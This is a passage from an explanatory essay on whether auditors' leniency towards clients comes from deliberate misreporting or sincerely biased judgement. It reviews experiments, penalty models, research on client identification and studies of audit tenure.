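Other weaknesses could make the gap look more like bias than it is. There was no neutral group, so the client's auditors may have been too lenient, the investor's auditors too strict, or both. The auditors also had to answer "Do you accept the accounting?", and someone advising an investor might reasonably refuse to accept an aggressive method that an external auditor would have to allow as within the rules.

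The researchers also did not ask the auditors for a confidential estimate and pay them according to its accuracy. The auditors had nothing to gain from lying in a questionnaire, which is some reason to think they answered sincerely. But they may have answered as they thought an auditor in that position would act. The experiment shows that a hypothetical client can influence auditors' answers, but not that it changes what they believe.

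### What agents said in private

The other two experiments measured private belief, but with volunteers recruited through newspaper advertisements and on university campuses instead of auditors. Each had 112 participants in groups of four, made up of the buyer and seller of a company called E-Settle and an agent for each. All four read the same report on the company. The buyer and seller then publicly stated what they thought it was worth. Each agent either endorsed their client's figure or suggested changes, and the agents recommended the highest price the buyer should consider and the lowest the seller should consider. The buyer and seller then negotiated.

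The agents also gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and were told to be as impartial as they could. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued E-Settle at $14 million, and an agent whose private figure came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3.

In the second experiment, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. Anyone who gave either average as their valuation would not have earned the bonus.

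The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the slant the agents believed. The midpoint between the two prices an agent recommended approximates the agent's public valuation, which can be compared with the private one.

| | Sellers' agents | Buyers' agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, public midpoint | $18.1 million | $11.0 million | $7.1 million |
| Second experiment, private valuation | $17.6 million | $9.8 million | $7.8 million |
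| Third experiment, public midpoint | $18.1 million | $10.7 million | $7.4 million |
| Third experiment, private valuation | $16.5 million | $11.3 million | $5.2 million |

If the agents had been deliberately misreporting, their private figures should have moved back towards $14 million, closing the gap. The gap did not close at all in the second experiment, and about 70% of it remained in the third. These shares are approximate because recommended prices are not quite the same as valuations, but most of the slant seems to have been sincere.

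Moore and colleagues considered another explanation, that the agents, who had just taken a public position, may have repeated it in private to avoid feeling inconsistent. This explanation fits the lawsuit experiments less well, because people in them made their guesses before they started to negotiate. And if an auditor comes to believe a figure because she has already defended it to the client, her belief has still changed.

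The second experiment also varied the agents' pay. Some received a fixed $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million by which the sale price favoured their side. In the arrangement most like an audit, a third group received $3 plus whatever future business, worth up to $10, their buyer or seller chose to give them.

The type of pay affected what agents did in public. Only 17% of those hoping for future business endorsed their client's figure without changes, compared with about half of the others. Two-thirds of the revisions they suggested were to a figure even more favourable to the client, so they weren't being stricter. But the type of pay had no significant effect on how biased the agents' private valuations were. Agents paid a fixed fee also favoured their side, although they gained nothing by it.

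The third experiment gave every agent $9 and varied how much contact they had with their client, the buyer or seller. Some agents never met their client, some sat next to them and only exchanged papers, and others first talked with them for a few minutes about their home towns, families and hobbies. The amount of contact made no significant difference to the bias in agents' private valuations. The average bias was $1.4 million among agents who never met their client and $3.5 million among the rest, but that difference could have been due to chance (p = .11).

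These null results are weaker evidence than they seem. Each experiment had only 56 agents, or about nine for each side in each condition. Given how widely the valuations varied, the gap between the two sides would have had to differ by roughly $8 million between two pay conditions to be statistically significant, so a pay scheme that doubled the bias could have gone unnoticed. A few minutes of small talk is also very different from working with a finance director for six years. The experiments show that people can become biased without a financial reason, but not how much a large fee or a long relationship adds.

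### How much the agents noticed

In both experiments, the agents suspected that they were biased. In the second, they rated how much their role had biased their private valuation at an average of 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. But when they had to estimate the size of the bias, their estimates were far too low.

| | Bias the agents reported | Distance from the experts' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agents, second experiment | $0.9 million too high | $2.9 million too high |
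| Buyers' agents, second experiment | $0.1 million too low | $4.2 million too low |
| Sellers' agents, third experiment | $1.1 million too high | $2.4 million too high |
| Buyers' agents, third experiment | $0.6 million too low | $2.6 million too low |

(The $2.9 million is the paper's own figure. An average valuation of $17.6 million would put the sellers' agents $3.6 million above the experts.)

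The agents could also bet on their accuracy by giving up the $3 bonus for a chance at $6, which they would receive if their valuation came within $1.5 million of the experts'. In the third experiment, 57% took the bet, but only 25% of all agents came that close. Their decisions to bet were no better than random.

The bias was therefore not completely unconscious, contrary to some versions of the behavioural view. The agents knew that their role might have affected them, but not by how much, so they could not correct for it properly. An auditor in the same position might honestly tell an inspector that she had allowed for the client's influence, when she had allowed for only a small part of it.

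### Forensic experts on a real fee

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) dealt with two objections to the earlier experiments by using professionals who thought the work was real. Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists often assess how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Critics had long suspected these experts of favouring whichever side hires them, but in real trials lawyers can pick experts who already lean their way. Murrie's group avoided this problem by assigning each expert to a side.

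Researchers paid 108 experts to review the same offenders' files, telling some they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence. The popular science site Big Think reports that the files came from four real cases that were already over. The experts scored each offender using two standard risk assessment tools, which are partly meant to make such judgements less subjective.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest of several differences, in the scores for one offender, was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert would have rated that offender as riskier than about 80% of the defence experts did. Murrie and colleagues say, though, that "some" experts showed the effect.

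Daniel Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science that the researchers were surprised by how easy the effect was to find. For auditing, this experiment is in some ways better evidence than the one with auditors, because the participants were paid a real fee and believed their scores would matter to someone. Its main limitation is that a court case has two opposing sides. An expert for the prosecution knows that the defence may hire its own, while Ruth is the only auditor and is supposed to serve investors who didn't hire her.

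The experts were delivering their scores to a lawyer, so some could have slanted them knowingly. Their later statements suggest that they didn't. According to Pacific Standard, Murrie and Boccaccini sent participants the scores so they could compare themselves with everyone else, and the experts still did not think they were biased. But they had nothing to lose by saying so. Asking them for a confidential score, with a bonus for matching the offender's actual record, would have better tested what they believed.

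### An experiment that would settle it

There is good evidence that people who take a side come to believe a slanted version of the facts, and fairly good evidence that professionals slant their conclusions towards whoever hires them. Nobody seems to have checked whether auditors with a real client believe their slanted conclusions, or published a replication of the 2010 experiment with auditors.

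Combining the two designs would test whether hired auditors believe their slanted conclusions. A researcher could take companies' loan records from ten years ago, remove the names, and hire auditors to estimate the losses. The records would include only what was known at the time, but the researcher would know how many borrowers eventually defaulted. Some auditors would believe that the company had hired them, some that an investor had, and some that a body that wanted only an accurate figure had. The employer would appear to control whether they got a second, larger job. Each auditor would sign a report and then give a confidential estimate, earning a bonus of perhaps several thousand dollars if that estimate came close to the actual losses.

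The experiment would have to be large. With about 65 auditors in each group, the 2010 experiment had just over a 50% chance of detecting a real gap of 8 points in approval rates. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 115 auditors per group. If the neutral auditors' approval rate fell halfway between those of the other two groups, the gap to detect would be only 4 points, and each group would need about 460.

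If the client's auditors reported lower losses than the neutral auditors but privately gave the same estimates as them, they would be deliberately misreporting, as the economic models assume. If their private estimates were as low as their reports, the bias would be in their judgement, as the behavioural view holds. To learn whether honest auditors can ever be impartial, the researcher would also need each auditor to judge dozens of files for different employers. The researcher could then average each auditor's answers, and might find that some auditors' averages were the same whoever was paying.

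## Can penalties and concern for future harm correct the judgement?

Bazerman and Loewenstein expected little from raising the penalty for approving a false loss forecast, though on the economic view a large enough penalty makes an honest report the better choice. In their testimony, they told the SEC to forget about "better training or stronger sanctions" and to remove the conflict of interest. In an earlier MIT Sloan Management Review article with Morgan, they had called the bias "impervious" to delayed and uncertain sanctions, which auditors would see as remote.

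Moore and Loewenstein later gave two reasons for this pessimism. They expected most auditing fraud to go undetected, and thought it impractical to set penalties high enough to make up for that. They also argued that immediate, certain events motivate people more than distant, uncertain ones, and noted research on crime showing that punishment deters much less when it is slow and unlikely.

Neither reason requires the auditor to be unaware of anything, so the behavioural view includes two separate objections to penalties. Auditors may care too little about a future penalty, or they may not believe they have done anything to deserve one.

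### Present bias and shifted belief in the honesty rule

In the earlier example, honesty paid because the expected penalty for signing, $2.06 million, was more than the $1 million average cost of objecting. Present bias adds a weight to the rule, written β, which applies to anything that does not happen straight away:

β × p × L ÷ (1 + r)^t > q × V

If β is 0.4, the penalty feels like only $0.82 million, which is less than the cost of objecting, so the auditor signs. The value 0.4 is illustrative. Any weight below about 0.49 would give the same result, but at 0.7 the penalty would feel like $1.44 million and the auditor would object.

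Present bias helps the client only to the extent that the unpleasant consequences of objecting come first. Leaving β off the right-hand side assumes that they are all immediate. That is true of the quarrel with the finance director and of a bonus that depends on keeping the account this year, but less true of the client's $2 million, which the firm would earn over several years. If that entire loss lay in the future, the auditor would discount it too. It would feel like $0.4 million, and honesty would again look like the better choice.

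Shifted belief lowers an auditor's estimate of p, the 5% chance that signing leads to a penalty. Suppose the 5% comes from a 50% chance that the forecast is wrong and a 10% chance that someone exposes it if it is. Ruth talks herself into thinking the forecast has only a 20% chance of being wrong. Her estimate of p falls to 2% and the expected penalty to $0.82 million, the same as before. But this time she gives the future its full weight, and she signs because she sincerely thinks the forecast is probably right.

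| Auditor | Chance the forecast is wrong, as the auditor sees it | Weight on later penalty | Expected penalty, as the auditor sees it | Penalty needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither error | 50% | 1 | $2.06 million | $24 million |
| Present bias | 50% | 0.4 | $0.82 million | $61 million |
| Shifted belief | 20% | 1 | $0.82 million | $61 million |
| Both | 20% | 0.4 | $0.33 million | $152 million |

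With either present bias or a moderate shift in belief alone, raising the penalty from $50 million to a little over $61 million makes objecting worthwhile for the auditor again. Penalties can therefore still deter auditors who make one of these errors, but they have to be larger.

The stronger claim holds only if beliefs shift further as the stakes rise. If a $70 million penalty frightens Ruth so much that she talks herself down from a 20% to a 15% chance that the forecast is wrong, the expected penalty is only $0.86 million and she still signs. If she becomes 99% sure that the forecast is right, the penalty would have to exceed $1.2 billion to stop her from signing.

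The two errors also call for different remedies. For a present-biased auditor, discovery after one year is hardly better than discovery after four, because β applies to both. The penalty would feel like $0.95 million, still slightly too little. A reviewer who might send the file back the same day is more useful, because the embarrassment would be as immediate as the quarrel. For an auditor whose belief has shifted, speed matters less than evidence that moves the estimate from 20% back towards 50%.

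Penalties large enough to work are harder to impose on individuals than on firms. Without present bias, the partner in the earlier example would have to face a personal loss of about $715,000, on top of a share of the firm's loss, for honesty to be the better financial choice. With present bias, at a weight of 0.4, the personal loss rises to about $2.5 million, or 12 years' pay at the 1992 average. A court can't collect more than a partner has, so Moore and Loewenstein's worry about impractical penalties is more convincing for partners than for large firms.

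Small penalties can backfire. Moore and Loewenstein describe a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which a day care centre began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late, apparently because they had started to treat the fine as a price. But drivers mostly stop at a stop sign on an empty road, because the law has made driving through it seem wrong. Moore and Loewenstein concluded that sanctions work best when they are severe and carry a moral judgement. Auditors might treat a modest fine for lenient estimates as a cost of keeping clients.

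### When beliefs respond to the stakes

Some economists have dropped the assumption that people first work out the truth and only then consider their interests. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) model people who enjoy looking forward to good things, so optimism makes them happier now but also leads them into worse decisions. The model assumes that people end up with the beliefs that give them the highest average well-being over time, counting both effects.

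A small bias typically brings a noticeable gain in comfort and does much less harm. In a simplified example with invented numbers, Ruth's comfort rises by 2 units for every percentage point she takes off her loss estimate, while the harm from the resulting mistakes is the square of the number of points. Taking off one point gives her 2 units of comfort for 1 unit of harm, and no other amount leaves her better off, so she believes 5% when the evidence supports 6%. If a larger penalty doubles the harm from mistakes, the best bias for her is half a point, and if the harm doubles again, a quarter of a point. Further increases keep shrinking the bias but never eliminate it.

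Brunnermeier and Parker describe this calculation as hard-wired and subconscious, so people cannot work backwards from their own beliefs to the true odds. There are also limits to what people can believe. They can overrate the chances of a lottery ticket they have bought, for example, but cannot expect to win without one.

Brunnermeier and Parker argue that stakes matter, citing experiments in which people are most optimistic when their answers do not affect their earnings. They add that weather forecasters and the people who set published betting odds make very accurate predictions, apparently for reasons other than repeated practice. This suggests that penalties could help, although weather forecasters, unlike auditors, have no client who wants a particular answer. In the lawsuit studies, however, a larger prize for accuracy did not visibly reduce the bias.

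In *Mindful Economics*, a survey of research on motivated beliefs, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) agree that people are more likely to deceive themselves when being wrong does them little harm. But they also explain how higher stakes can make self-deception worse. A homeowner who cannot easily sell has more reason to deny signs of a housing crash if the house is most of what they own. Bénabou and Tirole call these "stakes-dependent beliefs". They cite an experiment by Mayraz in which participants played farmers or bakers and forecast the price at which they would later trade. Participants' forecasts leaned towards the price that would benefit them, by an amount that varied with the money at stake.

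An auditor's past opinions can have the same effect as the house. If Ruth learns of a larger penalty before she first audits the oven company, she has nothing to defend and good reason to be careful. If she learns of it after approving forecasts of 4%, 3.5% and 3%, the penalty also makes it more frightening to admit that they were too low. The same reform could therefore improve a new auditor's judgement but deepen a long-serving auditor's denial about past mistakes.

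Denial can also spread through a firm. In Bénabou and Tirole's account, this happens when one person's refusal to face bad news makes the outcome worse for colleagues, who then find the truth harder to face. It is more likely when members of a group share the same fate, cannot easily leave, and face a disaster that is rare but severe. A partnership in which one lawsuit could wipe out everyone's capital roughly fits this description. A penalty big enough to destroy the firm, though meant to motivate reviewers, might therefore make them less effective, especially if the senior partners are in denial, since their view tends to spread to junior staff.

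Employing able staff may not protect against bias. Bénabou and Tirole cite studies in which people who scored well on tests of reflective and numerical thinking were less prone to self-serving errors on neutral questions, but more prone to them on politically charged ones.

These models were not built for auditors, and no one has shown that the forces they describe are as strong in an audit firm. But they do narrow the dispute between Antle and colleagues, who assumed that incentives affect only what auditors report, and Bazerman and his co-authors, who thought that penalties could not affect the bias. If beliefs respond to the stakes, incentives can change sincere judgements for better or worse, and the dispute is then about the effect's size and direction.

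### How the risk of a lawsuit changes the reading of evidence

Two experiments with experienced auditors suggest the effect is real. Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, varied engagement risk, the danger that working for a client will end in a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. The right accounting method depended on whether an amount could be "reasonably estimated". For some auditors, answering yes justified the method that made the company look better, while for others, who worked under a different standard, it justified the cautious one.

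The auditors were stricter when the risk was high, and they also read the standard in whichever way supported their choice of method. Because their reading depended on which method it supported, this design rules out the simple explanation that pressure makes auditors generally readier to call things estimable. But a lawyer can also argue for either reading of a phrase without believing it, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the auditors' private judgement had changed.

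In *Independence Threats, Litigation Risk, and the Auditor's Decision Process*, Blay (2005) asked 48 audit managers to judge whether a client would survive, gather more information online, and then suggest an audit report. Managers with more reason to fear losing the client read the evidence as pointing to survival and were more likely to suggest a report without a warning. Managers who faced a high risk of litigation read it as pointing to failure and were more likely to suggest a warning.

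Blay then checked whether the risks affected the choice of report other than through the managers' reading of the evidence. Once the analysis controlled for each manager's final evaluation of the evidence, the risks had no further detectable effect. Blay concluded that the managers had probably not chosen a convenient report that contradicted what they believed.

That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. With only 48 managers, the study could have missed a modest amount of deliberate misreporting. Managers might also have chosen a convenient report first and then described the evidence to fit it. Even so, the results suggest that penalties can affect biased judgement, because the threat of litigation changed how managers evaluated the evidence as well as what they proposed to do.

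The experiments are weaker evidence about penalties in practice, because a researcher who describes the risk of a lawsuit just before handing over the file makes that risk vivid. Ruth's lawsuit is four years away, and nobody mentions it during her ordinary work. Fear of a lawsuit may also make a manager too pessimistic. If the client's influence lowers Ruth's estimate from 6% to 5%, that fear might raise it back to 6%, or to 8%. Either way, she would be subject to two opposing biases, and her estimate would be correct only if they happened to cancel out.

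### What fees can reveal about leniency

Researchers have looked for the same pressures in real audits, often by studying companies in financial trouble, where the auditor must decide whether to warn that the company might not survive. If fees make auditors lenient, the clients who pay the most should receive fewer warnings than equally troubled clients who pay less.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found that the chance of a warning was unrelated to what a company paid for its audit, for other services, or for both together. They took this as a sign that auditors stand to lose more from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they gain from pleasing a client, as the economic view predicts.

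Later studies disagree. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange, in *The Effect of Non-Audit Fees and Industry Specialization*, list results from several countries, some showing fewer warnings for clients who buy more non-audit services and others showing no link. One American study found a link in 2004–2006 that earlier research had not found, and attributed the change to the period rather than the method. Another study, covering failed American companies from 2002 to 2013, found no link.

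Geiger and colleagues' own sample was 1,791 financially stressed Australian companies between 2004 and 2013. Where auditors earned higher fees for non-audit services, they issued fewer warnings, as regulators had feared. But they also made fewer mistakes of both kinds, warning fewer companies that survived and missing fewer that failed. Simple leniency cannot explain this pattern, because an auditor who goes easy on lucrative clients should raise fewer false alarms but miss more failures.

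The evidence on missed failures is thin. Only 97 of the companies failed within two years, and 39 of those had received no warning. A troubled company with a sound recovery plan may also be better able to pay for advice, in which case the auditor was right not to warn and the fee did not influence the decision. "Mistake" is also a rough label, because auditing standards do not require auditors to predict bankruptcy and a warning can itself frighten lenders away.

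The effect of a threat may fade. Li found that clients who provided more of their auditor's income were no more or less likely than others to receive a warning in 2001, but were more likely to receive one in 2003, just after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Kao, Li and Zhang later extended the data to 2011 in *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity* and found little association between a client's importance and warnings after 2003. They suggest that auditors had been reacting temporarily to public scrutiny. The Act's tougher punishments remained in force, so this pattern fits Moore and Loewenstein's view that a threat needs to feel close. But the data only compare more important clients with less important ones, so auditors could have stayed stricter with all of them.

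A finding of no link between fees and leniency is particularly hard to interpret, because a firm has both more to gain from being lenient with an important client and more to lose if the report is false. Suppose Ruth's firm has a second client, worth $4 million in future profit, and a false report on that client could cost the firm $100 million. All the amounts are twice those for the oven company. With a present-bias weight of 0.4, the penalty feels like $1.65 million and objecting costs $2 million, so the firm signs. It also signs for the oven company, where the penalty feels like $0.82 million and objecting costs $1 million. A researcher would find no link between fees and leniency, although the firm was too lenient with both clients.

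Even if researchers find a link, they cannot tell deliberate misreporting from biased judgement. They also cannot learn much about estimates like Ruth's from studying warnings. When a company goes bankrupt, anyone can check whether its auditor gave a warning, so the risk of exposure is unusually high. A loss forecast that was two points too low may never attract attention, so penalties that work for warnings could fail for such forecasts.

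### Harm to people nobody can identify

An auditor might resist a client out of concern for investors, even without fear of punishment. According to the behavioural argument, this concern is weak because the investors are statistical victims, people the auditor cannot identify individually. Moore and Loewenstein draw a comparison with hospitals, where an administrator who adopts a policy that leads to unnecessary surgery will probably find it easier to stick to the policy than a doctor who has to prescribe the surgery to a patient.

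Testing whether identification itself matters is difficult because learning who someone is usually means learning something about them, and that information might arouse the sympathy. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, separated the two by settling who the victim was without telling people anything about that person. Even this weak form of identification made people care more. It is also the form closest to an audit, where nobody has yet determined which investors will buy the company's shares at too high a price.

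More recent evidence casts doubt on the wider effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, covers a well-known 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic on donations to identifiable and statistical victims. Maier and colleagues tried to replicate it in 2024 and found no support for the effect. Identifying the victim accounted for between 0% and 0.3% of the variation in responses, so any effect is probably too small to matter in practice.

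Maier and colleagues also reanalysed earlier experiments and estimated an average effect close to zero. That estimate is more open to dispute than the failed replication. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* criticises the statistical method, which averages across several models. The method can pull an estimate towards zero twice, first through its starting assumptions about the size of the effect and again through the weight it gives to the possibility of no effect. The failed replication does not depend on that method, so it still counts against the 2007 result.

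The 2003 finding, which concerned whether the victim had been determined, is a little safer because Maier's group repeated a different experiment. But it would be unwise to rest much of the case against auditors on it. There is little reason to expect that putting a photograph of a retired investor on Ruth's desk would improve loss estimates.

This weakens the behavioural argument less than it might seem to, because both the identified and the unidentified victims in the charity experiments are strangers, whereas Ruth is choosing between strangers and a finance director she has known for six years. She could favour him because she likes him, even if identifying a stranger makes no difference to how much people care.

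Concern for investors would also fail for a more basic reason if Ruth sincerely thinks that 4% is a fair forecast. She would see no victims in this case, so caring twice as much about the victims of false accounts would change little.

### How to test whether penalties improve judgement

The experiment proposed earlier, in which auditors estimate losses from old loan records and then give a confidential estimate, could include a penalty. Each auditor would lose part of the fee if the signed estimate was far too low. Some would lose it within days and others a year later, with the amount adjusted for ordinary discounting. Some would learn of the penalty before opening the file. Others would learn only after signing an estimate for an earlier year that the penalty covered both years.

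If the penalty raised only the signed estimates, it would have curbed deliberate misreporting, but if it also raised the confidential estimates, it would have corrected beliefs. If an immediate penalty worked much better than a delayed one, that would suggest present bias. If auditors who had already signed one estimate became more optimistic in private when they heard about the penalty, that would support Bénabou and Tirole's warning about stakes.

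The researcher should penalise at least some of the auditors for estimates that are too high. Otherwise every auditor could escape the penalty by forecasting enormous losses, and the researcher would mistake caution for accuracy.

A regulator could run a simpler test on real audits. It could choose some at random and tell those auditors at the outset that inspectors would examine their loan estimates within a month of signing. Later, it could compare the estimates from both groups of audits with the actual defaults. This would show whether expecting a prompt and certain inspection makes auditors' estimates more accurate when a real client is paying, though it would not reveal what the auditors privately believed.

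## Does closeness to the client mislead auditors or inform them?

Penalties and inspections don't reduce Ruth's familiarity with the oven company. After six years, she likes the finance director and has signed off on the earlier forecasts. But she has also learned how the business works. She knows, for example, that pizzerias in ski resorts miss their payments every October and catch up in January. An auditor new to the account might count those loans as bad.

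Closeness could therefore make an auditor both less impartial and more accurate. Suppose a newcomer's loss estimates are right on average but are typically 2 percentage points too high or too low. Ruth's knowledge cuts that scatter to 1 point, while her loyalty lowers every estimate by half a point. Her typical error is then about 1.1 points (the square root of 1² + 0.5²), compared with the newcomer's 2. The newcomer would do better only if loyalty lowered Ruth's estimates by more than about 1.7 points.

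On these invented figures, a bank lending only to the oven company should prefer Ruth, but a fund that owns shares in 100 companies might not. If newcomers audited all 100, their mistakes would mostly cancel out, leaving an average error of around 0.2 points. If auditors like Ruth audited them, the half-point bias would remain in full.

### Auditors who identify with their clients

Research on loyalty mostly measures client identification, which Herda and Lavelle define in *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting* as the extent to which an auditor's self-concept comes from a perceived oneness with the client. An auditor who says "we had a good quarter" when discussing the client's results has probably started to identify with the client.

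Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, collected responses from 252 practising auditors and found that those who identified more with a client were more likely to accept its preferred position. Auditors who had more experience or identified more strongly with their profession were less likely to do so. Bamber and Iyer also point out that auditors need familiarity with a client to plan and carry out an effective audit.

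*Auditors' identification with their clients* (Svanberg and Öhman, 2015), a Swedish survey of 141 auditors at firms outside the four largest, found support for similar predictions. In another Swedish survey, *Client-identified auditor's initial negotiation tactics*, 152 experienced audit partners imagined negotiating with their largest client. The more they identified with the client, the more likely they were to choose to concede or compromise.

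Surveys cannot show whether feeling close to a client causes auditors to agree with its managers, because an auditor whose client keeps honest books has good reason to do both. The surveys also measure what auditors would do rather than what they believe, so some who accepted the client's position may have privately thought it was wrong.

Some forms of attachment may help. Herda and Lavelle found that identification with a client and commitment to it had opposite effects on objectivity. If identification is what reduces objectivity, as the other surveys suggest, an auditor can care about a client's welfare without adopting its point of view. A client's managers can also win auditors over in other ways. Neidermeyer (2017) surveyed 198 auditors in Sweden and found that they were less objective when the client's leaders had a "transformational" style, meaning they inspire others to share their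 goals. Identification explained only part of that link.

Bauer (2015), in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience*, ran two experiments in which auditor and client had no history together. Auditors who identified more strongly with the client, because they shared its values, agreed more with its preferred accounting. This did not happen when Bauer first reminded them that they were members of a profession. The reminder also made them more sceptical, and Bauer suggests it as a cheaper alternative to replacing auditors regularly.

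In a thesis on the same question, *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, Bauer gave experienced auditors either an ambiguous task or a clear one. Identification with the client affected their answers to the ambiguous task, but the results for the clear one were inconclusive. That fits Kunda's argument that people can reach the conclusion they want only when they can justify it, although there could also have been a small effect on the clear task that the study didn't detect. Unlike Bamber and Iyer, Bauer did not find that auditors with a stronger professional identity agreed less with the client, even when that identity was salient. Choosing auditors who care about their profession may therefore be less useful than getting them to think about it at the right moment.

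Bauer's auditors had never dealt with the client before, so loyalty apparently does not take years to develop. In the 2010 experiments by Moore and colleagues, a few minutes of small talk did not make agents significantly more biased, but chatting about home towns is different from discovering shared values. An auditor who admires what a company stands for could be as biased in the first year as in the sixth.

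### Polite requests and open threats

A close client can also ask for favours. Koch and Salterio (2017), in *The Effects of Auditor Affinity for Client and Perceived Client Pressure*, examined how much auditors would correct aggressive accounting when they felt close to the client and when its managers pressured them. According to Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma*, 144 German auditors with at least four years' experience of signing audit opinions took part in the main study, working through a case that contained outright errors and difficult judgement calls.

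Koch and Salterio encouraged auditors to consider the facts from the perspective of either the client or their own firm. They also varied what the client's managers said. In the milder version, the managers asked the auditor to consider the proposed corrections in light of merger talks. In the explicit version, they said the auditor should waive any further corrections and that keeping the account depended on the merger talks succeeding. Koch and Salterio used an established attitude scale to measure each auditor's affinity for managing client relationships.

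Auditors with greater affinity for the client proposed smaller corrections, and so did those who received the explicit demand. Pressure from the audit firm also reduced scrutiny. But auditors who felt the client was pressing them too hard proposed larger corrections than those who felt little pressure. Auditors with greater affinity were also more sensitive to how intense the pressure felt. Koch and Salterio re-analysed a 2003 experiment with American auditors and found a similar reaction.

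The explicit demand worked on average, but it backfired with auditors who thought it went too far. Koch and Salterio explain this with Kunda's point that people can reason their way to the conclusion they want only if they can still see themselves as objective. If the finance director asks Ruth to bear the merger in mind, she can accept 4% and still think of herself as fair. But if he tells her to sign or lose the account, she can hardly believe that she simply agrees with him. A friendly client may therefore win more concessions from an auditor than a threatening client would.

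The evidence for this has a weakness, because Koch and Salterio controlled what the managers said but not how much pressure each auditor felt. A strict auditor might both resent the demand more and propose larger corrections regardless of it. The finding about affinity has the same weakness, since the auditors already held their attitudes before the study.

Salterio told Smith School of Business that he had never met an auditor who wanted to be bribed, but had met many who identified with the client's managers. He traces the problem partly to audit firms competing by keeping clients satisfied. If he is right, a firm that judges its auditors by client satisfaction rewards the attitude that weakens their scrutiny.

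### Small changes that add up

Familiarity with a client can cause errors even when the auditor feels no affection for it. Suppose a furniture maker correctly values its stock of timber at $10 million. The true value stays the same, but each year the managers raise the figure by 3%. The auditor investigates only if the figure has moved by more than 5% since last year, so the growing overstatement never prompts an investigation.

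| Year | Managers' figure | Change from last year | Excess over true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.30 million | 3% | 3.0% |
| 2 | $10.61 million | 3% | 6.1% |
| 3 | $10.93 million | 3% | 9.3% |
| 4 | $11.26 million | 3% | 12.6% |
| 5 | $11.59 million | 3% | 15.9% |

Suppose an auditor treats the previous year's approved figure as correct each year, and after five years the figure is about 16% too high, though no single change was big enough to investigate. This can happen even if the auditor doesn't like the managers or fear losing the account. Comparing each figure with a fresh valuation would have exposed the problem in the second year.

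A new auditor will catch this only by starting from fresh evidence. One who inherits the file and applies the same 5% test will approve a sixth increase, to $11.94 million. But timber might really gain 3% a year, in which case the increases are correct. An auditor who has followed the business for years is probably best able to tell the difference.

The arithmetic shows only that a gradually changing estimate can pass a careless test. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, reported four laboratory experiments as evidence that people are also worse at noticing a gradual change than a sudden one. In the first, 76 people looked at photographs of jars holding about $10 in pennies and approved or rejected estimates of the amount. Half saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14, while the others saw the estimates rise by about 40 cents a round to $14. Over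 the last six rounds, when everyone saw the same inflated estimates, the reported approval rates were 24% after the sudden jump and 52% after the gradual rise.

Participants earned 4% of each estimate they approved. They also faced a 10% chance of a check, which cost them $5 if the estimate was off by more than 10%. Approving a bad $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents against an expected penalty of 50 cents, so some participants may have approved figures they did not believe. The fourth experiment removed that incentive by paying participants only for correct decisions. Its reported approval rates were 3% and 19%.

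These results should no longer count as evidence. Harvard concluded that Francesca Gino had manipulated data in at least four of her studies and revoked her tenure in May 2025, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Gino denies any misconduct. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023), on the blog Data Colada, had introduced a series on evidence of fraud in four papers, which did not include the 2009 paper.

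The courts have not settled whether Gino committed misconduct. In November 2026, a judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims but stressed that the ruling did not decide that question (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Harvard's counterclaim, which accuses her of giving it a falsified dataset in her defence, continues. Gino has asked the judge to reconsider one claim, for breach of contract (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

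None of this proves that the 2009 data are false. But readers normally trust that authors collected their data as described, and Harvard's findings make that trust unreasonable here without an independent check, which the available records do not provide. Bazerman's entry on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data, indicates that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments. Bazerman never had the raw data and lacks what he would need to reproduce the published results.

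Bazerman also took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and the replication did not confirm the original results. In February 2025 he wrote that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. The failed replication is evidence against the result regardless of the questions about Gino's work.

Auditors may still miss gradual change. Moral seduction, the slow build-up of pressure that Moore and colleagues described, remains plausible, but this paper cannot support it. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) cannot support it either, because it concerns how people's own small transgressions lead to larger ones, and an auditor who misses a gradual change in a client's estimate may have done nothing she recognises as wrong.

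### Do audits get worse as relationships lengthen?

If loyalty and drift outweighed knowledge, long relationships should produce worse audits. Whitehouse (2018) reported academic research that found worse audits by firms with long tenure, meaning many years with the same client. More recent studies have not found this. *Change or not to change* (2026) covers companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London stock market, from 2015 to 2019, and finds no significant link between an audit firm's tenure and audit quality, and no decline when tenure exceeds five or ten years. In Australia, *Auditor attributes and audit effectiveness through the lens of accounting errors* (2025) links longer tenure, for both firms and partners, to fewer accounting errors. It also finds that misstatements were more likely when the partner changed.

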